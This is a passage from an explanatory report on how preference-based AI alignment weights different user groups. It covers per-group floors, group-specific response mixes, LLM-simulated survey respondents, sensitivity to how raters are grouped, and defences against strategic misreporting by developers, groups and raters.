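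Giving each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it guarantees that a small group's favorite doesn't disappear, but it does little for the group's members. If 1% of people want C, the model gives C about 1% of the time regardless of who is asking, so a member of the group still gets something else in about 99 of 100 conversations.

### A minimum for every group

Another approach is to decide what each group must receive at the least, and to maximize the average only after that. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study this for the quality of preference labels. In their setting a language model predicts what each person would prefer, and the developer can afford to replace some of the predictions with human answers. Each person's "supervision utility" is

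U_i = 1 − (1/M) × Σ (predicted probability − actual choice)²

M is the number of comparisons for that person, the actual choice is 1 or 0, and the sum covers only the comparisons that still have a predicted label. The floor for group k is then a condition on its average:

average of U_i over group k ≥ u_k

If a person has ten comparisons and each prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25, their utility is 0.75. Buying four human answers raises it to 0.85. For someone whose predictions have an error of 0.10, utility starts at 0.90, so meeting a floor of 0.85 would not require buying any human answers.

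Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group below its floor even when the budget could have covered every floor. They also prove that, if each user belongs to exactly one group and the floors are achievable together, there are fixed group weights for which at least one allocation that maximizes weighted utility meets every floor. A floor can therefore justify giving a group more weight than its size alone would, by as much as the group needs to reach the floor.

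In their experiments, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated people gave them more than a third of the human labels. This raised the quality of their labels by 9 to 10 points but lowered it for the people who were worst off. Little of this effect remained after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied the weights, four settings differed by at most 0.13 points in how well the trained model predicted preferences. Picking comparisons where the predictions were probably wrong, instead of at random, improved the model's predictions by at least 0.37 points. These training tests used synthetic people and preferences, so real groups may behave differently, but the results show that good labels for a group don't guarantee a model that serves it.

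A developer could instead set the floors on the model's behavior. In the three-region example, if the model gives A with probability x, the share of people who get the response they prefer is 0.4 + 0.2x in the North and 0.7 − 0.4x in the East and West. A floor of 50% for every region is possible only at x = 0.5. A floor of 55% is impossible because the North requires x to be at least 0.75, while the East and West require it to be at most 0.375. As long as every region gets the same mix of responses, raising the share in the North lowers it in the East and West, and vice versa.

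### Different answers for different groups

That restriction is unnecessary when the system knows something about its users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF (Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback), a method that gives different groups different mixes of responses.

The hard part is that groups overlap. A retired woman with children belongs to at least three groups, which may prefer different answers, but she can get only one. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would avoid this conflict, but six groups can produce up to 64 combinations, most of them with very little data.

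GLHF keeps one mix of responses and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, then draws one response from the blend and a second at random from the rest. The user picks the one they prefer, which is the only comparison they supply. GLHF then shifts the mix of each of the user's groups towards the winner and gives more weight to groups whose own mix would have done better than the blend. The final model averages the blends from all rounds of training. Including "everyone" as a group ensures that the model also has an answer for people who belong to no other group.

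Brodkey and colleagues judge the result by its distortion for each group:

distortion_k = welfare of group k under its own best single mix / welfare of group k under the trained model

A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would if the developer had chosen one mix for that group alone. This avoids the flaw in the worst-group objective, because the benchmark is lower for a group whose members disagree.

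The guarantee rests on a bound for how much group k could still prefer some other fixed mix. Apart from a constant and a term that grows extremely slowly, the bound is

error_k ≈ √( (m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T × p_k) )

Here m is the number of possible responses, τ limits how far the model can move from its starting point, K is the number of groups, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, T is the number of users who gave a comparison, and p_k is the group's share of the population. Adding groups raises the error only slightly, because K appears only inside a logarithm. A group's size has a much larger effect. The expected number of raters from the group is T × p_k, so GLHF still has the problem of the 15 raters. For the same T, a group with 1% of the population has ten times the error of the population as a whole, and reaching the same precision takes 100 times as many users.

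With the constants included, the bound is very cautious. For four responses, six groups, τ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it takes about 190,000 comparisons to guarantee that no other mix would beat the model by more than ten points (55% to 45%) in the whole population. The same guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about 20 million.

Experiments gave much better results than the bound guarantees. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 participants in a public tasting, and turned each training participant's ratings into a single comparison. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

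| Method | Average distortion of the worst-off group | Share of its best welfare the group received |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 93% |
| Every coffee equally often | 1.12 | 89% |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 | 80% |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 78% |

NLHF, or Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a single mix that no other mix would beat in a vote of the whole population. NLHF and GLHF with one group both raised average welfare compared with serving the coffees at random, but at the expense of several subgroups. The worst-off group did worse than it would have with random serving. GLHF with six groups did best for every group tested.

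The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and most were broad categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about a 1% group. The method also requires the system to know a user's groups during every conversation, which means asking for personal details or inferring them. And it can't settle questions where a product needs one policy for everyone, such as which requests to refuse. For length, tone or emphasis, though, it can serve small groups better without serving other users worse, which no weighting rule can do.

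### Simulating the people who are missing

When a group has few or no raters, a developer might ask a language model to answer as its members would. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) tested how accurate such answers are. Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 a detailed profile of each participant in three surveys from early 2026 to create a "digital twin" of that person. It then asked the twins the same questions and compared the results.

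| Group | Average error of the simulated result |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 points |
| White | 12.5 |
| Asian | 13.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |
| Democrats and leaners | 13.6 |
| Republicans and leaners | 16.1 |

For comparison, a random sample of 15 people has an average error of about 10 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and less on a lopsided one. By that standard, the simulated results for Black adults were about as accurate as a poll of seven people. Each of Pew's twins was also modeled on a real member of the group who had already filled in questionnaires, an advantage that simulations of a missing group wouldn't have.

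Many of the errors were stereotypes. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42% in reality, and 72% thought it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, compared with 32%. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 86% of the simulated people considered billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of the real people. A model trained on answers like these would learn a caricature of the group, and the developer would have no answers from real members to check it against.

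The twins were also too similar to each other. In Pew Research Center's comparison, 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. Minorities within a group would be the first to disappear from such data. Using a second model to check the first would not help much either. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus on the same survey, and the two models did well on almost entirely different questions.

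Newer models may do better, but a study from December supports the same conclusion. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero in the multilevel formula. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a developer would most want to simulate.

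The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that simulated groups were mostly more alike than real ones. The simulations preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. A developer who relied on such data might conclude that a religious minority wants the same answers as everyone else.

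The most favorable evidence comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026), which fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 European countries to predict how each group differs from a reference. On opinion surveys, the model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well without the special training and were more accurate on new questions. The direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size, but knowing it could help a developer decide which groups to recruit first. Almost all the test questions came from families of surveys that the fine-tuned model had seen in training, so its record is best for groups and topics that pollsters have already covered.

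## Checking whether the choice of groups decides the result

In the three-region example, equal weights gave response A 40%, so response B won. Suppose the developer now merges East and West, whose residents have the same preferences, and splits the North into three groups of about 233 people, with 60% of each group preferring A. Nobody's preference has changed, but equal weighting now gives A (60 + 60 + 60 + 30)/4, or 52.5%, so A wins.

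| Groups | Equal weights | Square-root weights | Proportional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| North; East; West | 40% | 45.7% | 51% |
| North with East; West | 41.7% | 47.5% | 51% |
| North; East with West | 45% | 48.1% | 51% |
| Three parts of the North; East with West | 52.5% | 51.8% | 51% |

When all groups have equal weight, the North's influence depends on the share of groups that are Northern. That share is one in three at first and three in four in the last row.

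Much larger swings are possible. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people prefer B, the rest prefer A, and every group needs at least 100 members. A developer who knew everyone's preference and wanted to raise B's score could put the 300 into three groups of 100 and everyone else into a fourth. B's average across the groups would then be (100 + 100 + 100 + 0)/4, or 75%. A developer who wanted to lower B's score could put the 300 into one group with 300 supporters of A, and divide the other 400 people into four groups. B would then average (50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5, or 10%. These are the highest and lowest scores any grouping can give B with that minimum size.

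B can win with fewer than 300 supporters. If the minimum group size is m, then m + 1 supporters are enough. One group consists of m supporters, and the other contains the remaining supporter and everyone else. B gets all of the first group and a small share of the second, so its average across the two is just over half. With a minimum of 31, like the one Zhao and colleagues set for each survey question, B could win with 32 supporters out of 1,000 people.

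Developers usually can't sort people this precisely because real groups have to follow recorded attributes, but the values of those attributes can still be grouped in many ways. Zhao and colleagues started with six education levels, five income bands and six marital statuses. If only neighboring levels can merge, there are 32 ways to group the education levels and 16 ways to group the income bands. Marital statuses have no natural order, so any of them can merge, which gives 203 groupings. Together, the three attributes allow more than 100,000 combinations of groupings.

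### Why proportional averages stay the same

The last column of the table doesn't change, and a short proof explains why. Let x_i be 1 if person i prefers A and 0 otherwise. Group g has n_g members, and the population has N. The proportional average is

Σ_g (n_g/N) × (1/n_g) × Σ_{i in g} x_i = (1/N) × Σ_i x_i

The group sizes cancel, and the double sum counts everyone once because each person belongs to exactly one group. The right-hand side contains no groups, so no partition can change it. The proof also works if x_i is a rater's average loss, L_i. Any model then has the same total loss under every partition, so regrouping people doesn't change the training objective.

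No other value of the exponent α has this property. Splitting a group of n people into k equal groups with the same preferences changes its weight, before rescaling, from n^α to

k × (n/k)^α = k^(1 − α) × n^α

The factor k^(1 − α) is 1 only when α = 1. For three groups it is 3 under equal weights and 1.73 under square-root weights, which is why A also wins in the last row of the square-root column.

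The proof assumes that the developer knows the preferences of the whole population. With a sample, proportional weights correct for skew between groups but not within them, so weighting the same raters by region can give a different estimate from weighting them by age. Better recruitment narrows that difference. Under equal weights, the choice of groups would still matter even if the developer had asked everyone.

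### Majority answers and electoral districts

Proportional weights lose this protection if the developer first reduces each group to its majority answer. The same 510 supporters of A and 490 of B can be sorted into ten groups of 100 in different ways. If every group has 51 supporters of A, A wins all ten groups and gets 100% of the weight. If nine groups have 51 supporters of B each and the tenth has the other 31, A wins only the tenth group and gets 10% of the weight. Because the groups are the same size, equal and proportional weights are identical, and neither prevents the grouping from changing the result.

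Politicians who draw electoral districts exploit the same arithmetic. "Cracking" spreads opponents across many districts so that they narrowly lose each one, like the 49 supporters of B in every group. "Packing" concentrates opponents in a few districts, which they win with far more votes than they need, like the 69 supporters of A in the tenth group.

Equal-per-group averaging rewards a different tactic, which is to put supporters in small groups of their own. B got 75% because its 300 supporters were grouped this way, so each counted seven times as much as a supporter of A. Packing them together would have wasted votes in an election between districts of equal population. The closest electoral parallel is malapportionment, where districts have unequal populations but the same number of seats. *Reynolds v. Sims* banned this for state legislatures, but mapmakers can still crack and pack districts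 of equal population.

Voting theorists have studied which rules are immune to such tactics. In *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, Chambers considers rules that treat all voters alike, respect unanimous votes, and give the same outcome whether officials count votes directly or district by district. He proves that the outcome must either ignore the proportions of the vote or change whenever they change. An average meets this condition because 51% and 90% support for answer A remain different numbers, but a majority vote doesn't because it gives "A" in both cases.

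When voters choose from a fixed list of options, only extreme rules give the same result however the voters are grouped. Chambers shows in *Consistent representative democracy* that these rules let each voter veto certain options. For example, one such rule chooses A only if everyone prefers it, and B otherwise. The districts don't affect the result, but one person who prefers B can overrule 999 who prefer A. Merlin and Bervoets reach a similar conclusion about two-step elections in *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*. A developer who wants one winning answer per group is therefore unlikely to find an acceptable rule whose result doesn't depend on the choice of groups.

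### The same problem on maps

Geographers call their version the modifiable areal unit problem, in which statistics about areas can change when someone redraws the boundaries. In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor combined Iowa's 99 counties into larger areas in many different ways. The correlation between an area's share of Republican voters and its share of older residents ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the boundaries. The state's overall share of Republican voters stayed the same, as we would expect from the proof.

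Boundaries can also hide a badly served group. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm makes decisions about 52 people on a map. Overall, 54% of the decisions are unfavorable, but in one small area 90% are. A boundary through the middle of that area would group its residents with neighbors on each side who fared better, so neither half would stand out. Age bands can hide a group of raters in the same way. If people between 45 and 55 share a complaint about a chatbot, a division at 50 splits them between a younger group and an older one.

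### Wrong shares and other formulas

Proportional weighting also needs correct population shares. If the developer believes that the North has 65% of the population instead of 70%, A's result falls from 51% to 49.5% and B wins.

Errors in the groups' population shares can make the result depend again on how the population is divided. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 are women and half are over 60, but the two attributes are related, so 350 people are women over 60. Of these, 80% prefer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. Grouping by age alone gives the correct overall figure, 54%. A developer who groups by both age and gender but knows only the separate totals might multiply them and assume that women over 60 are 25% of the population. The estimate would then be 50%, a tie. Wu and colleagues multiplied separate totals because only those were available in a common form for the countries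 they studied.

Some formulas, such as group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, don't use an average. In the earlier example, a statement with 90% agreement in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one ranked well behind a statement with 70% in both. If the larger group is split into five groups with the same opinions, the first statement (0.9⁵ × 0.2 = 0.1181) ranks just above the second (0.7⁶ = 0.1176).

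### Splitting groups and the worst-served group

A worst-group objective depends on the partition in a more predictable way. Measure how well a model serves each person, and suppose a group with average m splits into two parts of n₁ and n₂ people, with averages m₁ and m₂. Then

m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The weighted average of the two parts is m, so at least one part must be at or below m. If the original group was the worst served, the new minimum is therefore at or below the old one. If another group was the worst served, that group is still there, so the minimum can't rise. Splitting a group can therefore only lower the worst group's average or leave it unchanged. This is true for every model, so the best worst-group average any model can achieve also falls or stays the same.

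Conversely, a developer can raise the reported worst-group figure by merging groups, without changing the model. In the fairness gerrymandering example, the model scored 70% for both men and women, but 50% for two of the four groups that combined gender and ethnicity. Reporting results by gender alone would therefore raise the worst-group figure from 50% to 70%.

Splitting a group into several with the same preferences doesn't affect a worst-group objective. If the North is divided into three such groups, the lowest group score stays the same, whereas giving every group equal weight triples the North's weight before rescaling. The lowest score falls when the split separates people whom the model serves differently, or makes groups so small that their results differ by chance. Suppose a model satisfies 60% of people in each of ten groups, and the developer samples 15 people from each. On average,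 the lowest satisfaction rate among the ten samples will be about 40%.

Which group comes out worst also depends on the attribute and the survey. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the survey answers of American demographic groups by mixing the answers of several language models, and measured the remaining error for each group. Among religious groups, Protestants were hardest to match in a 2017 survey on gender and health, but agnostics were hardest in a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. Among ideological groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently hardest to match. Among income groups in the 2021 survey, people earning $100,000 or more were hardest.

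A developer who gave extra weight to the worst-served religious group would thus have favored Protestants based on one survey and agnostics based on the other. The surveys differed in topic and year, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The differences were also modest, since the hardest groups had errors only 5% to 20% above the average for their attribute.

Weighting can change who is worst off. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues gave priority to the tenth of simulated people for whom a model's predicted preferences initially seemed least accurate. The quality of these people's preference labels rose by 3.3% to 3.8%. But quality fell by 0.2% to 0.6% for the people who ended up worst off, some of whom were not in that original tenth. A developer who picks a group to protect at the start should therefore check again at the end which group is worst served.

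### Duplicate responses and duplicate groups

Splitting the North created near-copies of one group. The method in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) protects against duplicate responses, but not against duplicate groups of people like these. It draws on the idea that a good voting rule shouldn't change an election's winner because a near-copy of one candidate joins the race.

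In ordinary reward model training, adding many near-copies of one response can change the rewards of all the others. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each response a weight that reflects how distinctive it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

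In their illustration, the space is a square, and the responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response beside it lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42, so together they have only slightly more influence than the single response had.

The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o mini, which also simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies of some descriptions moved art into first place. With the new weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average rewards. The test used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how often duplicates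 cause trouble in practice.

The method's only input is the share of choices that each response wins against each other response, so it cannot account for who the raters are. Its guarantee assumes that these shares match the population's. If a developer first gives each group equal weight, A's share against B is 40% or 52.5%, depending on how the raters are grouped. The method discounts duplicate responses, but A and B are different responses, so the difference carries through to the rewards.

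*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) offers the closest existing idea for handling duplicate groups, which is to have similar items share their weight. The method was designed for AI benchmarks made up of several tasks, where each task in effect acts as a vote on which model is best and two similar tasks shouldn't count double. The paper also points out a flaw in the weights of Procaccia and colleagues, which can differ greatly between two nearly identical items. In the square, the third response has a weight of 0.025 and its near-copy has 0.395.

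If weight sharing were applied to user groups, the three parts of the North would share one vote, and East and West would share another. Each vote would have half of the weight, so A would get 45% under both the original partition and the new one. But a group's influence would then depend on how unusual its preferences are, and a developer would have to decide how to measure that. East and West agree about A and B but may disagree about everything else. Berriaud and Wattenhofer note that equal treatment matters greatly among voters but isn't required among benchmark tasks. Raters are people, so the case for letting them share a vote is much weaker than it is for tasks.

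### Choices that often go unreported

Reports usually name the attributes that define their groups, but smaller decisions, such as how to handle an "other" category, can matter as much. Suppose a survey lists five large religions and ten small ones. If all groups are weighted equally, the small religions get two thirds of the total weight when each is its own group, but one sixth when they are combined as "other". The category can also be large. In the American census data that *One Model Many Scores* (2023) used to study fairness measurements, 16% of people were recorded as "Some Other Race alone".

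Minimum group sizes force a similar decision. If the minimum in the three-region example is 150, the West is too small to stand alone.

| What happens to the West | Equal weights | Proportional weights |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with the East | 45% | 51% |
| Merged with the North | 43.1% | 51% |
| Dropped | 45% | 53.3% |

Dropping the West changes even the proportional result, because the proof applies to regrouping people, not removing them. Zhao and colleagues removed people separately for each attribute, so someone who gave no marital status could still be included in the political comparison. Results for two attributes can therefore differ partly because they describe different people.

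A study can also leave out groups defined by a combination of attributes. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with people who had rated online content, but only for the ten larger groups formed by crossing age, gender and region. On three of its four datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. They could have agreed even less with a smaller group outside the ten, and the results would not show it.

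Differences in the number of ratings per item can distort comparisons between groups, even when every group is present. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examined how closely models' predictions match different groups' ratings. Many items had only one rating from a Black or an Asian rater. A prediction either matches a single rating or misses it, whereas five people's ratings spread over several points of the scale. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each item, the differences between groups shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few reversed. For instruction-trained models, the differences by race shrank but kept their direction.

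*One Model Many Scores* measured how large the combined effect of such decisions can be. The researchers trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether Americans have public health insurance, and scored the fairness of each version in 28 ways. They varied whether to compare White people with everyone else or to compare each racial group separately, whether to drop certain groups, and whether to use all of the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles County. Each score runs from 0, when error rates are the same for all groups, to 1.

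Changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. One typical model scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The range probably overstates the uncertainty about how the models treated large groups. When the researchers compared racial groups separately, the score was the largest gap between any two of them. The smallest group made up 0.01% of the data, so a few people could produce a gap close to 1. But a reader who saw only one of the 28 scores couldn't know this.

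### Running the check

A developer should list the user groupings they will test before seeing which response wins under each. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of instead trying several attributes and reporting the one that makes an algorithm look fair. It compares this to p-hacking, where researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until they get a statistically significant result.

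A partition is defensible if we have reason to expect its groups to differ on the prompts, if population figures exist for those groups, and if each group has enough raters. Region, age and first language might all qualify for a question about politeness. The list of partitions should include coarser and finer versions of the same attribute. Every partition should keep everyone in the data, with a separate group for people who didn't report the attribute. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing coarse and fine groups on the same questions and testing combinations of attributes that were absent from training. They would also keep questions on which the groups agree, because a model that produces differences there is stereotyping.

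Most of the check requires no training. For prompts that many people have rated, the developer can recalculate each response's share under every partition, as in the first table of this section, and count how often the winner changes. The developer then needs to retrain the reward model only for partitions that change the winner. If there are too many combinations of choices to test, a random sample may be enough. In *One Model Many Scores*, analyzing 1% of the 61,440 versions identified the most influential design decisions almost as well as analyzing all of them.

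The next step is to compare the real groups with random groups of the same sizes, using the kind of shuffling test that Prabhakaran and colleagues applied to safety ratings. In the three-region example, with random groups of 700, 200 and 100 people, A would average 51% under equal weights, and about 95% of the results would fall between 48% and 54%. The real regions give A 40%, far outside that range, so chance doesn't explain the regional difference. But B would also win in about a quarter of the random groupings, because A's overall lead of 51% to 49% is so narrow that equal weights can reverse it even when people are grouped at random.

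Comparing with random groups matters even more for worst-group results, because some group always comes last. The developer should compare the real worst group with the worst group in each shuffle, using the same number of ratings per item.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict how individuals rate toxic comments, using data from 5,002 Americans. One version of the model had an extra component for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. Another had the same components but assigned people to them at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones. For women, for example, the accuracy scores were 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100.

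Both versions had also learned from each person's earlier ratings, which may have made the group label redundant. The result shows only that the labels added little information beyond those ratings, not that the groups had the same views. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that a later study by Orlikowski and colleagues, with a larger model, also found no benefit from demographics. Zhao and colleagues suggest using random groups to separate the effect of a demographic label from other properties of a group's data, such as how much its members disagree, but they didn't run that test.

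Researchers who study electoral districts use a related check, in which they generate many possible maps by computer and compare a proposed map with them. *All Politics is Local* (2022) looks for areas that could have formed their own district and where most residents support the same party but are outvoted in their current districts. A large fraction of the maps generated for Wisconsin had no such areas, but many of those for Michigan did. If a flaw appears in nearly every possible map, we can infer little from it about the person who drew one of them. The same applies to a flaw that appears in nearly every possible way of dividing raters into groups.

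The published result should give the whole range, the size of each group and the number of people left out. For the four partitions in the first table, A gets 40% to 52.5% under equal weights and 51% under proportional weights. If the winner changes within the range, the developer can't present the result as simply what people prefer, and has to defend the partition or use proportional weights. Picking the option that wins under the most partitions doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on which partitions are included. B wins under three of the four, but adding two more ways to subdivide the North could make it three each, just as splitting the North gave A more of the groups.

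## Preventing manipulation of groups and weights

Regrouping the three regions turned a win for response B into a win for A, although nobody had changed their mind. A developer who has seen the answers could do this on purpose. An organization that speaks for a group could claim more members than it has, or ask to count as several groups. An individual rater could pretend to belong to a group whose members carry extra weight, or make a mild preference look strong. Researchers have caught people giving false identities in paid surveys, but most of what they know about the other tactics comes from proofs and simulations.

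### Choosing groups after seeing the answers

The developer can manipulate results most easily because it holds the data and doesn't have to disclose the alternatives it tried. It could group raters in several ways and publish the result of only one without making a false statement. Public cases involving rater groups are hard to find, partly because an outsider would need the raw data to detect them.

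Public rankings of AI models have a similar problem. Critics objected that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on LMArena and published only the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirmed that every company may test several versions before release, and argued that the resulting bias quickly disappears as new votes come in.

That argument works when an advantage comes from luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a 50% chance of winning any vote, and each gets 2,000 votes, the best of the ten will win about 51.7% of its votes by chance. After another 2,000 votes, its overall win rate will drop to about 50.9% on average. But new votes don't correct the advantage from a favorable partition, because it comes from the grouping and not from noise.

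### Claiming more members or more groups

An organization's best tactic for gaining weight depends on the weighting rule. Before rescaling, claiming c times as many members multiplies a group's weight by c^α, where α is the exponent in the earlier formula, while counting as k equal groups multiplies its total weight by k^(1 − α).

| Rule | α | Effect of claiming twice the members | Effect of counting as two groups |
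|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | Weight × 2 | No change |
| Square root | 0.5 | Weight × 1.41 | Weight × 1.41 |
| Equal | 0 | No change | Weight × 2 |

No value of α removes both the incentive to inflate a group's headcount and the incentive to split the group. Proportional weighting leaves only the incentive to inflate, which is easier to police because auditors can check a headcount against a census or membership list. Splitting is harder to police because whether two congregations are one group or two is often a matter of judgment.

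Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, analyze what happens when groups report their own sizes and preferences. Each group knows its true size w_i and how much its members like each response, and it can lie about both. The developer then trains the model that maximizes

Σ_i w_i × v_i − penalty

where v_i is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the model's responses, and the penalty grows with the distance from the starting model.

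If reporting is free, a group that overstates w_i pulls the model towards its own preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that a group usually benefits from lying about its preferences too. For example, a group that likes every response at least a little can gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite response, whatever the other groups report.

They also tested both kinds of lie with Llama-2-7B. One group valued harmless answers and the other valued humor, and their sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. A group got a model it liked better when it either overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other group. The experiment used reward models in place of people, so it shows that lying would benefit a group, not that real groups lie.

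### Making groups pay for their influence

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose comes from auction theory. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, each group pays for the harm that its participation does to everyone else:

payment = others' welfare if the group had stayed away − others' welfare with the group included

Both terms also subtract the training penalty, which the following example leaves out. Suppose one group of 510 people prefers A and another group of 490 prefers B. Each person values their preferred response at one unit and the other at zero. If both groups report honestly, A wins and B's supporters pay nothing. If B's supporters claim to have 530 members, B wins and they gain 490 units. But A's supporters lose 510 units, so B's supporters must pay 510 and end up 20 units worse off than if they had reported honestly.

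VCG payments guarantee that a group can't gain by lying on its own, but they don't protect against groups that coordinate. One group can therefore still gain influence by posing as several. Suppose B's supporters register as two associations that each claim 520 members. Either association could outvote A's 510 supporters without the other, so removing one wouldn't change the outcome. B's supporters therefore get their preferred response, and neither association pays anything.

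Payments are more realistic in the setting Sun and colleagues consider, where departments of a company or hospitals in a city share the cost of one model, because those groups have budgets and can sign contracts. In a public consultation, a wealthy group could pay the same bill more easily than a poor one. Even honest winners would have to pay, since A's supporters owe 490 units for getting what the majority wants. The developer could give every group a fixed sum in advance without affecting the incentive to be honest, but the sum would have to cover the largest possible bill.

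Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation, because it requires an extra training run with each group left out, or 40 extra runs for 40 groups. The developer could reuse versions saved during the main run, but then telling the truth would no longer be strictly guaranteed to be a group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early preserves that guarantee, but the developer may owe a group money.

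### Exaggerating preferences

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments impractical in many real applications and look for training methods that work without them. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the others do. The paper uses an example to show that existing methods are not strategyproof. In everyday terms, one rater in the example cares only about detail and another cares only about warmth.

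| | Balanced response | Detailed but cold response |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater pretends to dislike warmth, which makes the detailed response win and raises their own benefit from 0.5 to 0.75. The second rater gets nothing, and the true total benefit falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce the total to almost nothing, however many honest raters there are.

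Worst-group objectives can be manipulated with the same lie because they reward people for seeming worse off than they are. Suppose the second rater cares equally about detail and warmth, so the balanced response is worth 0.5 to them and the first rater's favorite is worth 0.375. With honest reports, the balanced response wins because both raters get 0.5 from it. If the first rater claims to get nothing from it, they appear to be the worst served, and training switches to their favorite.

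A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare with k raters, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting. If at least three outcomes can win and the rule involves no chance, voters can sometimes gain by lying unless the rule always follows the same voter. With 100 raters, that voter's favorite may be worthless to the other 99, who agree on something else.

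Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favorite, has the same problem. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favorite, and all of them like the same second choice almost as much. Random dictatorship will never choose that second choice. It will always choose one person's favorite, which the other 99 may not like at all.

This worst case may be rare. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare in each of four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 raters from Community Alignment. Population-proportional alignment, the method of Kim and colleagues, allows some manipulation but limits how much a group can gain from it according to the group's size.

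Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each rater values each feature of a response, then using the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last rater claims 500 instead, the median is still 3, but the average rises from 3 to 102. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

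Using the median to prevent manipulation requires that the model can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as brevity and thoroughness. The median also ignores sincere differences in strength. If three raters value warmth at −1 and two value it at 5, the median of −1 would make the model less warm, while the average of 1.4 would make it warmer. A median also can't protect against someone who controls more than half of the accounts.

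### Intensity without a scale

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only pick one of two responses, because the Bradley-Terry model treats more consistent choices as a sign of a stronger preference. Under the model, a rater with a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A picks A in 60% of repeated comparisons, while a rater who acts as if the gap were ten times as large picks A in 98% of them.

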